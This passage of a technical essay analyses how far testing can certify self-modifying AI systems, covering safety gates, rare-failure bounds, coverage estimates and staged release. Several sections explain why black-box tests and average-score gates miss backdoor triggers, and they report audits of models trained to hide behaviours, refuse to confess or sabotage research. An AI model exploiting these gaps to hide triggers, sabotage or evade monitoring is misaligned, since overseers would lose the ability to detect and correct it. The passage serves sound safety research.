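where β is between 0 and 1. The values of C and β depend on how much the two kinds of candidate overlap. For example, suppose the gate sees a single number that follows a bell curve for each kind, with the centres one standard deviation apart. Scrivens calls this a separation of 1, and the inequality then holds with C about 2.72 and β equal to 2/3.

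Wu and colleagues' budget makes u_n fall roughly as 1/n², so s_n is at most a constant multiple of 1/n^(4/3), and its sum over all n is finite. With a 5% budget and a separation of 1, that sum is at most about 1.1. Even if every candidate were safe, the gate would accept only about one of them on average, however long the series ran.

Scrivens also calculates an exact ceiling on how many safe candidates the gate can accept in a finite series. The example has a million steps, and the u_n add up to 1, so the gate would accept one unsafe modification on average if all the candidates were unsafe. The best strategy is to divide this total equally, which gives each step a one-in-a-million chance of accepting an unsafe candidate. The threshold must then be 4.75 standard deviations above the centre of the unsafe curve. That is 3.75 above the centre of the safe curve, so the gate accepts only about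 87 safe candidates out of a million. Scrivens compares this with about 500,000 for an ideal verifier that accepts half of all safe candidates and no unsafe ones.

### Does the argument apply to testing?

The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on its assumptions, including one about the budget. The infinite-series result covers only budgets that fall at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p above 1. Scrivens acknowledges that a gate may be able to meet both conditions with a slower schedule, such as 1/(n ln² n). The finite ceiling still applies, but it keeps rising, from 33 acceptances in 10,000 steps to 87 in a million.

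The most important assumption is that the overlap stays fixed. This is realistic for a gate that uses only the weights to predict safety. *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) tested 18 such gates on a 240-weight network that steers a simulated robot around obstacles. All 18 either kept accepting unsafe versions or rejected nearly everything. On three other simulated robots, the measured separation was between 0.06 and 0.09, so the weights contained very little information about safety.

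A gate that *runs* the candidate can collect more evidence by making more comparisons. Suppose a good candidate gains 0.1 per comparison and a bad one gains nothing. After n comparisons, the separation between their average results is about 0.1 × √n. Putting this separation into Scrivens's formula for a million steps gives the following ceilings.

| Comparisons per candidate | Separation | Maximum acceptances in a million steps |
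|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 87 |
| 400 | 2 | 2,950 |
| 900 | 3 | 39,800 |
| 2,500 | 5 | 597,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | Nearly 1,000,000 |

With 10,000 comparisons per candidate, the impossibility disappears for practical purposes. Scrivens's experiments are consistent with this, since two gates that could run the full safety check on each candidate accepted 37 and 78 safe versions and no unsafe ones. Scrivens has shown that a gate can't rely on a fixed amount of evidence per candidate while its error limit keeps shrinking.

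Wu and colleagues prove a similar result but draw a more modest conclusion. Suppose the α_k add up to δ, and no set of test results is more than C times as likely for a real candidate as for a useless one. The chance of acceptance at test k is then at most C × α_k, so the expected number of acceptances is at most C × δ. Because this bound is finite, acceptances must eventually stop. But with 512 win-or-lose comparisons per candidate, C can be as large as 2^512, and the bound is then more than 10^152 acceptances even when δ is 5%. Wu and colleagues note that the result can't be used to predict when a real system would stop, and that it may not apply to a gate that collects more evidence over time.

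### A verifier that starts from a safe system

Scrivens's alternative is a verifier that never accepts an unsafe modification. It starts from a version that is known to be safe, with some margin m to spare. In the robot example, m is the closest the robot ever comes to an obstacle. If changing the weights by a distance d can move the robot's path by at most L × d, then every version within a distance

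r = m/L

of the safe one must also be safe. The verifier only has to measure how far the weights have moved.

The difficulty is that r is tiny. In one experiment it was 0.0073, while the random modifications in the tests of the other gates typically moved the weights by about 0.15. When Scrivens made the modifications about 30 times smaller, the verifier accepted all 500. In another run, the best improvement within a single safe region was about 3%. To go further, the system has to run the full safety check again to establish a new safe region around its latest version. For the robot, this check took 410 milliseconds, compared with 0.01 milliseconds for measuring the distance.

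For a language model, the full safety check is the hard part. Scrivens applied the method to a model with 7.6 billion parameters, which went through 42 safe regions in 200 training steps. The value of L was only an estimate at this scale, and the more thorough of the two safety checks used just 50 prompts. It caught 20 violations that the simpler check had missed. By the 3/p rule, 50 clean random tests rule out only failure rates above about 6%. Scrivens says that the experiment tested the mechanism, not the adequacy of the safety check. The verifier can show that a new version behaves much like one that has passed the check, but any rare failures in the checked version carry over to the new one. The comparison of 87 with 500,000 is therefore between a gate with limited evidence and a verifier that is given the safe region in advance.

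### Losing ground on tasks that used to work

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a different kind of ceiling. Its framework, which Wu and colleagues call Safe Harness, starts from the premise that agents usually modify themselves in response to failures, and that fixing those failures may break tasks that used to work.

Let Z be the share of tasks on which the current agent fails. Their first rule measures how much a candidate adds to the overall score by doing better on those tasks, and how much its results change on the rest. If the average change on the rest is at most d, the overall improvement is at least

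(gain from failed tasks) − (1 − Z) × d.

The gate accepts the candidate only if this is positive after allowing for measurement error. Suppose d is 5% and each task either succeeds or fails. If the current agent fails 20% of the time, the candidate must raise the success rate by more than 4 percentage points (5% of 80%), which is possible because there are 20 points to gain. Once the current agent fails less than about 4.8% of the time, even a perfect candidate can't gain enough to pass.

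This ceiling comes from the rule, which treats every change on the other tasks as a possible loss, and not from any limit on the agent. A second rule measures each candidate's actual losses and can accept improvements above the ceiling. However, Cai and colleagues prove that in the worst case the number of test runs must still grow at least in inverse proportion to the gap between the agent's score and a perfect score. The testing plan they show to be sufficient needs a number of runs that grows with the inverse square of that gap.

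They also ran an experiment on data-science programming tasks that shows how many improvements a gate can miss with too few tests. Three methods of generating modifications produced 96 outputs each. With only 48 validation tasks per setting, the gate accepted two of the 288. Both appeared to be real improvements, but in later repeated tests, between 26% and 39% of the outputs from each method appeared to meet the target for improvement.

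### Average scores and rare failures

All these statistical gates control changes in average performance. Wu and colleagues write that their guarantee does not bound catastrophic losses, and Cai and colleagues write that theirs covers expected reward and average changes. The system can become more dangerous with each accepted modification, even if every acceptance is correct by these standards.

In Wu and colleagues' experiment on an image classifier, each candidate went through 25,000 random comparisons with the incumbent. The gate accepted the first candidate, which was right in 3,941 cases where the incumbent was wrong, and wrong in 954 where the incumbent was right. This is overwhelming evidence of higher average accuracy, but the test gives all 954 new errors the same weight, whether they are harmless or disastrous.

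A rarer defect probably would not appear at all. If a modification introduces a defect that causes a failure once in 100,000 demands, the chance that 25,000 tests all miss it is

(1 − 0.00001)^25,000 ≈ e^(−0.25) ≈ 78%.

In the other 22% of cases, the failure would usually appear once and lower the candidate's score by 0.004 percentage points, which would almost never change the gate's decision.

Giving catastrophic failures more weight in the score doesn't remove the need for more tests. Suppose one catastrophe counts as much as 10,000 ordinary failures. A candidate that reduces ordinary failures by 10 percentage points is then worse overall if it causes a catastrophe more than once in 100,000 demands. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 tests without a catastrophe. Cai and colleagues discuss protecting particular groups of tasks separately, but the gate would then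 need enough tests from each group.

The risk budget works as well for rare failures as for averages. A gate could require each candidate to pass ln(1/α_k)/p tests without a catastrophe, where p is the highest acceptable rate. By the same two-line proof, the chance of ever accepting a candidate with a worse rate is at most δ. The fixed standard also prevents a gradual decline, because it doesn't depend on the incumbent. With δ at 5% and p at one in 100,000, the first candidate needs about 370,000 clean tests and the thousandth about 1.7 million.

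The first 1,000 candidates together need about 1.5 billion tests. If each candidate had its own 5% limit and the series had no budget, they would need 300 million, so the budget multiplies the number of tests by about five. Lowering the acceptable rate to one in a billion multiplies it by another 10,000, to 15 trillion.

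## Does testing fall behind as the system grows, however capable the tester?

Jake Taylor, who established the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now runs Axiomatic AI, thinks AI systems are outgrowing our capacity to check them. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), he compares the problem to chip-making. A factory can test a finished wafer and learn only that it failed, or it can measure the wafer after each step and find out which step went wrong in time to act. AI developers mostly test at the end, and they ship a new product every six months.

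Wang and colleagues worry about self-modifying systems for a different reason. Behavioural tests certify only the version tested, but long-run safety depends on the learner that will produce later versions.

Taken to their extreme, these arguments imply that as a system grows, tests can establish less and less about its behaviour, however capable the tester. Neither source goes that far. Taylor believes that public testing tools and engineers working inside AI companies could let testing keep up, and Wang and colleagues want to add to behavioural tests, not abandon them. But if this claim is true, investing in better testers can't make a self-modifying system safe.

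### Two kinds of coverage

The simplest argument that testing falls behind is based on *input coverage*, the share of all possible inputs that the tests have exercised. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a billion different tests cover 40% of all two-token prompts, one in 125,000 three-token prompts, and about one in 10^85 prompts of 20 tokens. Each extra token makes input coverage 50,000 times smaller. A tester whose computing power doubled every year would need nearly 16 years to make up for one extra token.

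*Usage coverage* is the share of the usage distribution that the tests have exercised, so a common input counts for more than a rare one. It is usually much higher than input coverage, because almost all possible prompts are gibberish that nobody sends.

A claim about the failure rate doesn't require high coverage of either kind, because the 3/p rule for random tests doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs. Similarly, an opinion poll of 1,000 randomly chosen voters is about as accurate for a large country as for a city.

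Testing therefore doesn't fall behind just because the input space grows. If a model used to read single pages and now reads whole books, the same number of random tests supports the same bound on its failure rate.

### More versions a year

A system that changes often is harder to keep up with. Suppose users send M demands a year, and the developer will accept a probability E of any failure during the year. Every version must then meet the standard for the whole year's use, which takes 3M/E clean tests by the earlier 3M/ε result. If the developer releases v versions a year and each starts without a record, the total is 3vM/E. Dividing by M gives the number of tests per real demand:

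3v/E.

With E at 1%, one version a year requires 300 tests for every demand, and 50 versions a year require 15,000. These figures give 95% confidence in each version separately. To be 95% confident in all 50 together, the tester has to replace the 3 with about 6.9, which raises the requirement to about 34,500 tests for every demand.

Earlier evidence can lower these numbers if the developer knows that an update affects only a few demands. Otherwise, the tester needs to learn more from each test. The rare-event methods described earlier make this possible for failures that someone can name, and *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to inputs. The researchers gave three fairly small models school maths problems made from templates with varying names and numbers. Their software first draws these values at random. In each later round, it more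 often draws the values that appeared in problems the model got wrong, until the sample is full of failures. Importance weights then correct for the biased sampling.

The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template. On another template, the saving for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was about 4-fold with a majority vote over 4 answers and 16-fold with a vote over 16. Voting removes random slips, leaving failures that are more concentrated and so easier to target.

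The table divides 3v/E by the published gains, with E at 1%.

| Method | Gain over plain sampling | Tests per demand, 1 version a year | Tests per demand, 50 versions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | None | 300 | 15,000 |
| Unsafe versions (Angell and colleagues) | 10 | 30 | 1,500 |
| Failure-prone inputs (Kim and colleagues) | Up to 156 | 1.9 | 96 |
| Iterative unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | Over 800 on average | Under 0.4 | Under 19 |

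In theory, the best of these methods would make testing require fewer resources than deployment for a system that changes once a year, but not for one that changes weekly. The figures are optimistic because each gain was measured in an experiment that suited the method, and the largest gain came from the experiment with the most artificial events.

On the other hand, gains tend to be larger for rarer failures. A system with a billion demands a year and a 1% tolerance needs a failure rate of one in 100 billion, 100 times lower than any in those experiments. A gain of 15,000 is conceivable at that rate, but those experiments don't show that it is achievable.

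For common failures, testers already keep up with frequent releases. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, includes reports on five models dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. In a contest later that month, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models to try to break their safeguards. They succeeded on 2.8% of attempts, with rates from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least. The contest averaged about 220,000 attempts per model, far more than needed to measure rates of this size. But even if every attempt had failed, testers using the 3/p rule could have ruled out only success rates above about one in 73,000 for attempts of that kind.

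### Longer tasks

The ratio of testing to use stays the same when tasks get longer, even though each test takes more time. Suppose a system does the same total hours of work in tasks that are ten times as long. It then does a tenth as many tasks, so each can be ten times as likely to fail for the same overall risk. The tester needs a tenth as many tests, and each takes ten times as long, so the total testing time is the same.

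Calendar time is a more serious problem. With 50 versions a year, each version runs for about a week. If a task takes ten days, no test of it can finish before the next version arrives. Running more copies in parallel gives the tester more results, but not sooner. The developer has to slow down updates or test the task in pieces, which is close to what Taylor recommends. But a piece from the middle of a task is a realistic test only if it starts from the kind of files and notes that the agent would have produced by then.

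Grading also takes longer when each run contains more work. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes 3 million clean runs. If a person needs ten minutes to check each run, grading them all takes 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years. If each check takes an eight-hour day, the total is 12,000 working years. At that scale models have to do the grading, and the result depends on how well they recognise failures.

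Some hard tasks are easy to grade. Taylor gives the example of an unreleased OpenAI model that solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. It produced proofs that a computer can check, so anyone could download and verify them in minutes. The effort needed to check such a proof has little to do with how hard it was to find. Taylor thinks engineering, biotechnology and defence lag behind, so whether grading keeps up with capability depends on the field.

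### Kinds of input that nobody has tested

A growing system also meets new kinds of input. A tester can estimate how much of its use consists of kinds that the tests have never included, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking. His colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. After n random tests, count the kinds that turned up exactly once, and call this number N₁. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the probability that the next input is of a kind never tested is

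N₁/n.

Suppose a tester sorts 10,000 random tasks by the combination of tools and file types they involve, and 600 combinations appear only once. The tester would then estimate that 6% of future tasks will involve a combination the tests missed.

It may seem odd that inputs the tester has seen can reveal how many remain unseen. To see why this works, take any one of the n tests and pretend that it came last. It would have been of a new kind at that point only if none of the other tests were of the same kind, which is true of exactly the N₁ tests whose kind appears once. The share of tests that would have been a surprise is therefore N₁/n. In symbols, if kind j has probability p_j, the expected value of N₁/n is

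Σ p_j (1 − p_j)^(n−1),

which is exactly the probability that an input is of a kind absent from n − 1 others.

How quickly the untested share falls depends on how many rare kinds there are. Suppose the jth most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/j^s, where s is greater than 1. After n tests, the tester has probably seen the kinds with frequencies above about 1/n, which are roughly the first n^(1/s) of them. The share of use that remains in the rest is then proportional to

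n^(−(1 − 1/s)).

The closer s is to 1, the heavier the tail of rare kinds and the slower the fall.

| Value of s | Untested share falls in proportion to | Increase in tests for a tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/n^(1/2) | 100 times |
| 1.5 | 1/n^(1/3) | 1,000 times |
| 1.25 | 1/n^(1/5) | 100,000 times |

To get from 6% to 0.6%, the tester in the example would need a million tests if s is 2 and a billion if s is 1.25. The same mathematics applies to debugging, with defects in place of kinds. In Littlewood and Strigini's command and control system, the estimated failure rate fell roughly as the inverse square root of testing time, which corresponds to an s of about 2.

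However, a large untested share doesn't invalidate the 3/p rule. Suppose 6% of use is of kinds the tests missed, and the system fails on all of them. The untested share would have been about as large shortly before testing ended, so the last few hundred random tests would almost certainly have included some such failures. A random sample with no failures is therefore also evidence about unseen kinds. The untested share matters more to a tester who works through a fixed list of kinds or has to make a promise about each kind separately.

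The Good–Turing estimate leaves out kinds that appear only after testing, such as tasks that use a tool the agent built yesterday.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. With 20 tools, there are about 10 trillion sequences of ten tool calls, so if each sequence is its own kind, almost every long task is new. If a kind is just a pair of consecutive calls, there are only 400, and a few thousand tests could exercise nearly all the common ones. The right definition depends on how many conditions have to coincide to cause a failure.

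### Most software faults need few conditions

Failures in ordinary software usually require very few conditions to occur together. Richard Kuhn, Dolores Wallace and Albert Gallo published the best-known evidence for this in 2004. Using failure reports from several kinds of software, they counted how many conditions had to combine to cause each failure. For example, a shop's website has a two-condition fault if it crashes only when a customer pays by card and uses a discount code.

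| Conditions needed | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% |
| 2 or fewer | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% |
| 3 or fewer | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 or fewer | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% |
| 6 or fewer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The strongest evidence that testing can keep pace with growth is how few tests it takes to try every combination of a few settings. A program with 34 on/off settings has about 17 billion possible configurations, but there are only 742,016 ways to choose four settings and fix each one on or off. A random configuration includes any given one of these combinations with probability 1/16, so n random tests all miss it with probability (15/16)^n. After about 210 random tests, fewer than one of the 742,016 combinations remains untried on average. A carefully designed list of 85 tests covers them all.

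If the program grows to 34,000 settings, the number of configurations becomes far larger, but about 640 random tests are enough to leave fewer than one four-way combination untried on average. The number of tests needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of settings.

However, reported failures are probably simpler than those nobody has found. The tester also needs a list of the conditions that might matter, and nobody testing GPT-3 would have listed "the prompt contains a certain Reddit user's name".

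The closest evidence for language models comes from Kim and colleagues. In three of their examples, a single value in the problem template accounted for 81%, 82% and 86% of a model's failures. One model often got a simple multiplication wrong when the fraction in the problem was 2/7, and another kept miscalculating 35 × 43. These look like faults with one or two conditions. But they reported only on templates with enough failures to measure, and the templates reduced each problem to a short list of variables. A free conversation has no such list, and it isn't clear how to count its conditions.

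### A trigger that could be anything

At the other extreme is a failure that depends on one arbitrary input. Suppose exactly one of N possible inputs triggers the failure, each is equally likely to be the trigger, and on every other input the system behaves exactly as a harmless one would. A black-box tester who makes q queries then finds the trigger with probability at most

q/N.

The proof doesn't assume anything about how the tester chooses queries. A tester with a fixed strategy may use all the earlier answers to choose each new query. Until it hits the trigger, the system answers exactly as a harmless one would, so the tester makes the same queries it would have made to a harmless system. Running the strategy on a harmless system therefore gives the list of q queries in advance, and the tester succeeds only if the trigger is on that list. The list has at most q different entries, and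 each is the trigger with probability 1/N, so the probability of success is at most q/N. If the tester makes some choices at random, this bound holds for every possible outcome of those choices, and therefore on average.

Suppose the trigger is an arbitrary string of tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the tester makes a million queries a second. A superintelligent tester would do no better than one that tries the inputs in alphabetical order.

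| Length of the trigger | Possible triggers (N) | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 50,000 | 0.05 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 2.5 billion | 42 minutes |
| 3 tokens | 1.25 × 10^14 | 4 years |
| 4 tokens | 6.25 × 10^18 | 200,000 years |
| 5 tokens | 3.1 × 10^23 | 10 billion years |

If the trigger works anywhere in a prompt, a tester can try almost 100,000 strings at once with a prompt of 100,000 tokens. This cuts the search for a four-token trigger to about two years, but the search for a five-token trigger would still take 100,000 years.

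### What gives a tester an advantage

The q/N bound fails when any of its assumptions is false, and real defects often violate at least one. For example, the triggers may not be equally likely. A person who plants a backdoor might choose a date, a name or a company, and an accidental defect is more likely to involve a strange file format than a random string of words. The same proof then shows that the tester's best chance of finding the defect is the total probability of the q most likely triggers. Knowledge and intelligence help here because they improve the tester's guesses about which triggers to try first.

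A tester may also be able to tell a near miss from a complete miss. Suppose a program compares a five-token password one token at a time, and the tester can see how far the comparison got. The tester can then find each token separately, which takes at most 5 × 50,000 = 250,000 queries instead of 3 × 10^23. Many fuzzing programs use this kind of partial feedback by watching which parts of the code each input reaches. Liu and colleagues similarly use a language model's internal activations to judge which unfinished outputs are worth following up.

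The trigger may leave traces elsewhere in the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues published a scanner in 2026 that finds triggers without knowing in advance what they are or do. The scanner gets the model to reproduce poisoned training examples it has memorised, then checks which fragments have a suspicious effect on the model's outputs and internal attention patterns. This works only if the attacker used poisoned data and the model memorised it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), which describes the scanner, reports only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoor trained for that study. The signature-based backdoors described earlier leave no such clue in the model's answers.

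Simulation can run dangerous situations far more often than they occur in real life. For self-driving cars, researchers have trained simulated traffic to produce mostly safety-critical moments, which sped up evaluation by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. The upper end of that range would be enough for 50 versions a year at a 1% tolerance. But a collision is easy to recognise, and engineers know roughly which movements of nearby cars lead to one. There is no equally clear list of dangerous situations for an agent that writes software.

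Developers can also keep N small by design. Suppose a component accepts only three fields, each with 100 permitted values. It has a million possible inputs, and at 1,000 a second a tester can try them all in about 17 minutes. The tester can repeat this after every update, however large the model behind the interface becomes. This works only if the component has no memory between inputs and always gives the same output for the same input. The system must also be unable to widen the interface by itself. Few useful agents could work entirely within such limits, but the part that authorises payments or deletes files might.

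### Automated auditors

Several experiments in 2026 tested how well AI auditors find defects that researchers planted. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

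The auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time with questioning alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which had another model write many different openings for the model under test to continue as plain text. The auditor's success rate averaged 22.2% across all tools on the hardest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from examples and had the stronger training against confession.

Tools for reading or changing a model's internal activations raised the auditor's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. The tools sometimes showed the right evidence, but the auditor often ignored it, failed to interpret it or followed false leads. The auditor was a small model, so a stronger one might make better use of the tools.

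One planted behaviour had a condition much like a trigger. The model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary questioning rarely uncovered this. Another tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. With that tool, the auditor identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The tool was black-box, but the q/N bound didn't apply because the model's other outputs revealed the condition.

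Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide the sabotage, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 test conversations. After up to two hours with the results, a human researcher correctly identified all five versions. The automated auditor's report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had correctly flagged nearly all the incriminating conversations individually, but averaging over thousands of conversations, many with milder misbehaviour, hid that evidence. A gate that relies on average scores could miss sabotage in the same way.

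On a harder task, the best AI auditor fully identified 32% of planted flaws, and AI-assisted humans fully identified 17% (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026, *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*).

These experiments measure whether auditors can find a defect without knowing what to look for. Sampling methods that look for a named failure can't measure this. But most of the planted behaviours were fairly common in the right context, so the results reveal little about one-in-a-million failures. None of the three experiments made the audited system more capable along with the auditor, so they can't show whether testing would fall behind as both improve.

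### Growth in what the system can learn

A theorem from 2025 gives one precise sense in which growth can make testing fail. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* considers a learner that can change the family of rules it chooses from. A family's capacity, or *VC dimension*, is the largest number of inputs for which the family can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. Rules of the form "answer yes if x is above t" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule can answer yes to the lower of two inputs and no to the higher. Rules based on the sign of a polynomial in x of degree d have a VC dimension of d + 1.

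Under the standard learning guarantee, a learner given enough random examples will probably do nearly as well as the best rule available, whatever distribution the examples come from. The theorem is that this guarantee survives self-modification if and only if the rules in all the families the system could reach through modifications it would accept, taken together, have finite VC dimension.

Suppose an agent predicts answers with a polynomial and raises its degree by one whenever this improves its score on a fixed set of examples. If the set has m different inputs, a polynomial of degree m − 1 can match any answers, even random ones. Once the agent reaches that degree, a perfect score is no longer evidence that it will be right on other inputs.

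*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* proposes a gate with two conditions to prevent this. The candidate must come from a family, fixed in advance, whose capacity is at most K. It must also reduce the error on n separate validation examples by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is roughly

√[(K + ln(1/δ))/n]

and δ is the accepted chance that the validation results mislead. With probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted change then lowers the true error by at least τ. The gate can reuse the same validation examples for any number of candidates, because the guarantee covers every rule in the family at once. It can't go on accepting changes forever, though. If the error starts at 20%, can't fall below 5%, and must drop by at least one point each time, the gate accepts at most 15 changes.

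The guarantee requires more validation examples as capacity grows. Leaving out constant factors, an ε of 1% takes about 10 million examples if K is 1,000, and 10 billion if K is a million. A system that fits in B bits has a VC dimension of at most B, so the theorem's condition holds for any system that can't add memory without limit. But B is so large for a large language model that no practical set of examples would make ε small.

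This supports the claim that testing falls behind only when the system reuses its test data. A frozen candidate needs 3/p fresh random tests, whatever its capacity. The theorem also covers average error on a fixed distribution, not rare failures. The gate's guarantee holds only if the system can't weaken the gate.

### When each side is right

Let G be the efficiency gain of the best available testing method, and let c be the computing that the developer spends on tests, as a multiple of the computing spent on real use. If a test costs about as much as a demand, testing keeps pace as long as

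c × G ≥ 3v/E.

If E is 1%, a developer who spends a tenth as much on testing as on serving users needs a G of 3,000 to release one version a year and 150,000 to release 50 versions a year. A more capable tester can raise G by finding failure-prone inputs or building better simulations. If the frequency of updates doubles every year, G must also double every year unless the developer spends more on tests or tolerates more risk.

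The strong claim is right when a tester's skill can't help. Under plain sampling, G is 1 whoever runs the tests, and for an arbitrary trigger in a black box, no tester can beat q/N. The claim is wrong for failures that need only a few known conditions, interfaces narrow enough to test completely, and outputs that come with a proof. In those cases the system can grow a great deal without much extra testing. Most failures of AI agents probably lie between these extremes, where whether testing keeps up depends on whether testers improve faster than systems change.

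A gate that tests each new version before it runs answers the objection that tests certify only the current version. The number of tests needed then grows with v, the number of versions. But some agents rewrite their tools during a task. If such an agent keeps its changes, every task creates a new version, so v equals M and the ratio of tests to tasks becomes 3M/E. At a million tasks a year and a 1% tolerance, that is 300 million tests for each task.

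A developer can avoid this by restoring the agent to the same saved state after every task. The agent can still rewrite its tools while it works, but the saved state and the rewriting procedure together count as one fixed system. That brings v back to 1, and the 3/p rule applies to whole tasks, including any modifications the agent makes during them. However, the agent loses its improvements at the end of each task unless the developer saves them as a new version and tests that version.

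## What can support a safety claim that testing alone cannot?

Airliners are far safer than software tests alone could have shown. Suppose tests establish that each critical system on an aircraft fails dangerously at most once in 10,000 hours. Bishop (2013) calculates in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that with 100 such systems per aircraft and 50 million flight hours a year worldwide, this bound would allow 500,000 fatal accidents a year. The actual number of airliner accidents was about 40, from all causes. Factors other than testing must account for the difference, and some of them might help with self-modifying AI systems.

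### Repairing defects before they cause an accident

Bishop's explanation is that most failures don't cause accidents, and that engineers fix the defects behind them. Let p_fix be the chance that engineers diagnose and remove a defect after any one failure. The defect causes a second failure only if the first repair didn't work, a third only if the first two didn't, and so on. The expected number of failures is therefore at most

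1 + (1 − p_fix) + (1 − p_fix)² + … = 1/p_fix.

If a failure leads to an accident with probability p_acc, then N dangerous defects cause at most

N × p_acc / p_fix

accidents on average, over the whole life of every copy of the software.

The failure rate doesn't appear in this formula. A defect that often causes failures reaches its expected number of failures sooner. The bound can therefore hold even if an incorrect specification led testers to misjudge the failure rate, as long as N includes the defects in the specification.

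In Bishop's example, an aircraft system has one dangerous defect. Engineers have a 10% chance of fixing it after each failure, because they have to reconstruct events from flight recordings. Backup systems and pilots usually cope, so one failure in 1,000 causes an accident. That gives at most 10 failures and 0.01 accidents on average, provided the airlines ground the fleet during each repair. If a growing fleet keeps flying through three-month repairs, the figures rise to 21 failures and 0.021 accidents. The chance of never having an accident is still about 98%.

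In 2013, no regulator or safety standard accepted this kind of argument. One objection is that it averages risk over the life of the fleet, so the earliest passengers may face a much higher risk than average.

Self-modification also undermines two of Bishop's assumptions. He assumes that N is fixed, but each modification can add defects. If each one adds 0.1 dangerous defects on average, 1,000 modifications add 100, and with Bishop's other figures the bound rises to one expected accident. The chance of repair, p_fix, can also fall. If a defect hides its own failures or disables the monitoring, p_fix is close to zero and the formula no longer gives a useful bound.

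The argument also does not cover a first failure that nobody can undo. Then p_acc is 1 and the bound is at least one accident per defect, even if engineers always succeed at the first attempt. Luo and colleagues similarly note that restoring a robot's old software does not repair an object the robot has broken. For such failures, limited exposure helps only if it is short enough that the failure probably never happens. A defect that causes a failure once in a million demands has a 1% chance of doing so in 10,000 demands.

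### Starting with limited use

A developer can also release a system to a few users, and use their experience as evidence for a wider release. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, think this explains how aircraft certification works in practice. Let f be the probability that the software has no dangerous defects, and q its failure rate if it has some. The chance that it handles n demands without a failure is

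f + (1 − f)(1 − q)^n.

This never falls below f, however large n gets. Careful design and review can justify a high f, and failure-free use then provides some protection in case the software is defective. Rushby and colleagues find that when f is above 90%, r flights without a failure raise the worst-case prediction well above f for a total of up to about 10r flights.

Flight tests might provide 1,000 flights, while a successful type of airliner may make 100 million or more. At the start, certifiers only need enough confidence for the first few months of a small fleet, and those months then provide evidence for the next few. If each stage multiplies the total number of flights by ten, five stages take the total from 1,000 to 100 million.

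The size of these steps depends heavily on f. If f is 90%, the first tenfold stage has at least a 93% chance of passing without a failure. If the assessor rules out flawless software, which is more realistic for a large learned model, the chance is only 10% by the earlier formula n/(n + M).

Staged release doesn't remove a defect either. If software fails once in a million flights, the failure is just as likely to occur within the first million flights whether the fleet grows in one step or five. But with staged release, fewer copies are in use when something goes wrong, and minor incidents may give a warning before a serious one. These advantages help much more with failures that people can survive and repair.

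Anthropic has adopted a form of delay that could serve this purpose. In November 2026 its chief executive proposed legislation that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers may use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic will itself wait 14 days, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). Lifland calls this commitment an experiment.

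Amodei presents the waiting period as a way to limit speed, but it could also provide evidence. Anthropic's internal agents make about a billion decisions a month, so 14 days of similar use would provide about 470 million. If those decisions were independent and correctly graded, a clean record would put an upper bound of about one in 150 million on the failure rate. But the record would contain no capabilities research, the use the developer wants to approve. It would also miss any harm that takes longer than two weeks to appear.

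The delay also limits how many generations of models can help build their successors. A 14-day wait allows at most 26 a year, and a 60-to-90-day wait allows four to six. However, Amodei's proposal applies only to models with significantly greater capabilities, so it might not cover a series of small modifications. Lifland estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, but this generously assumes that every incremental improvement has to wait.

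### Several versions that check one another

Engineers often protect against a broken part by installing three copies and using the majority output. The software equivalent is to have separate teams write three versions of a program from the same specification. If each version fails on a share p of inputs, independently of the others, the chance that at least two fail on the same input is about 3p². When p is one in a million, that chance is about three in a trillion.

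Butler and Finelli show how much the result depends on assuming that the three versions fail independently. Under that assumption, if the versions run once a second for an hour, the chance that the vote goes wrong is about one in 100 million. Without it, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

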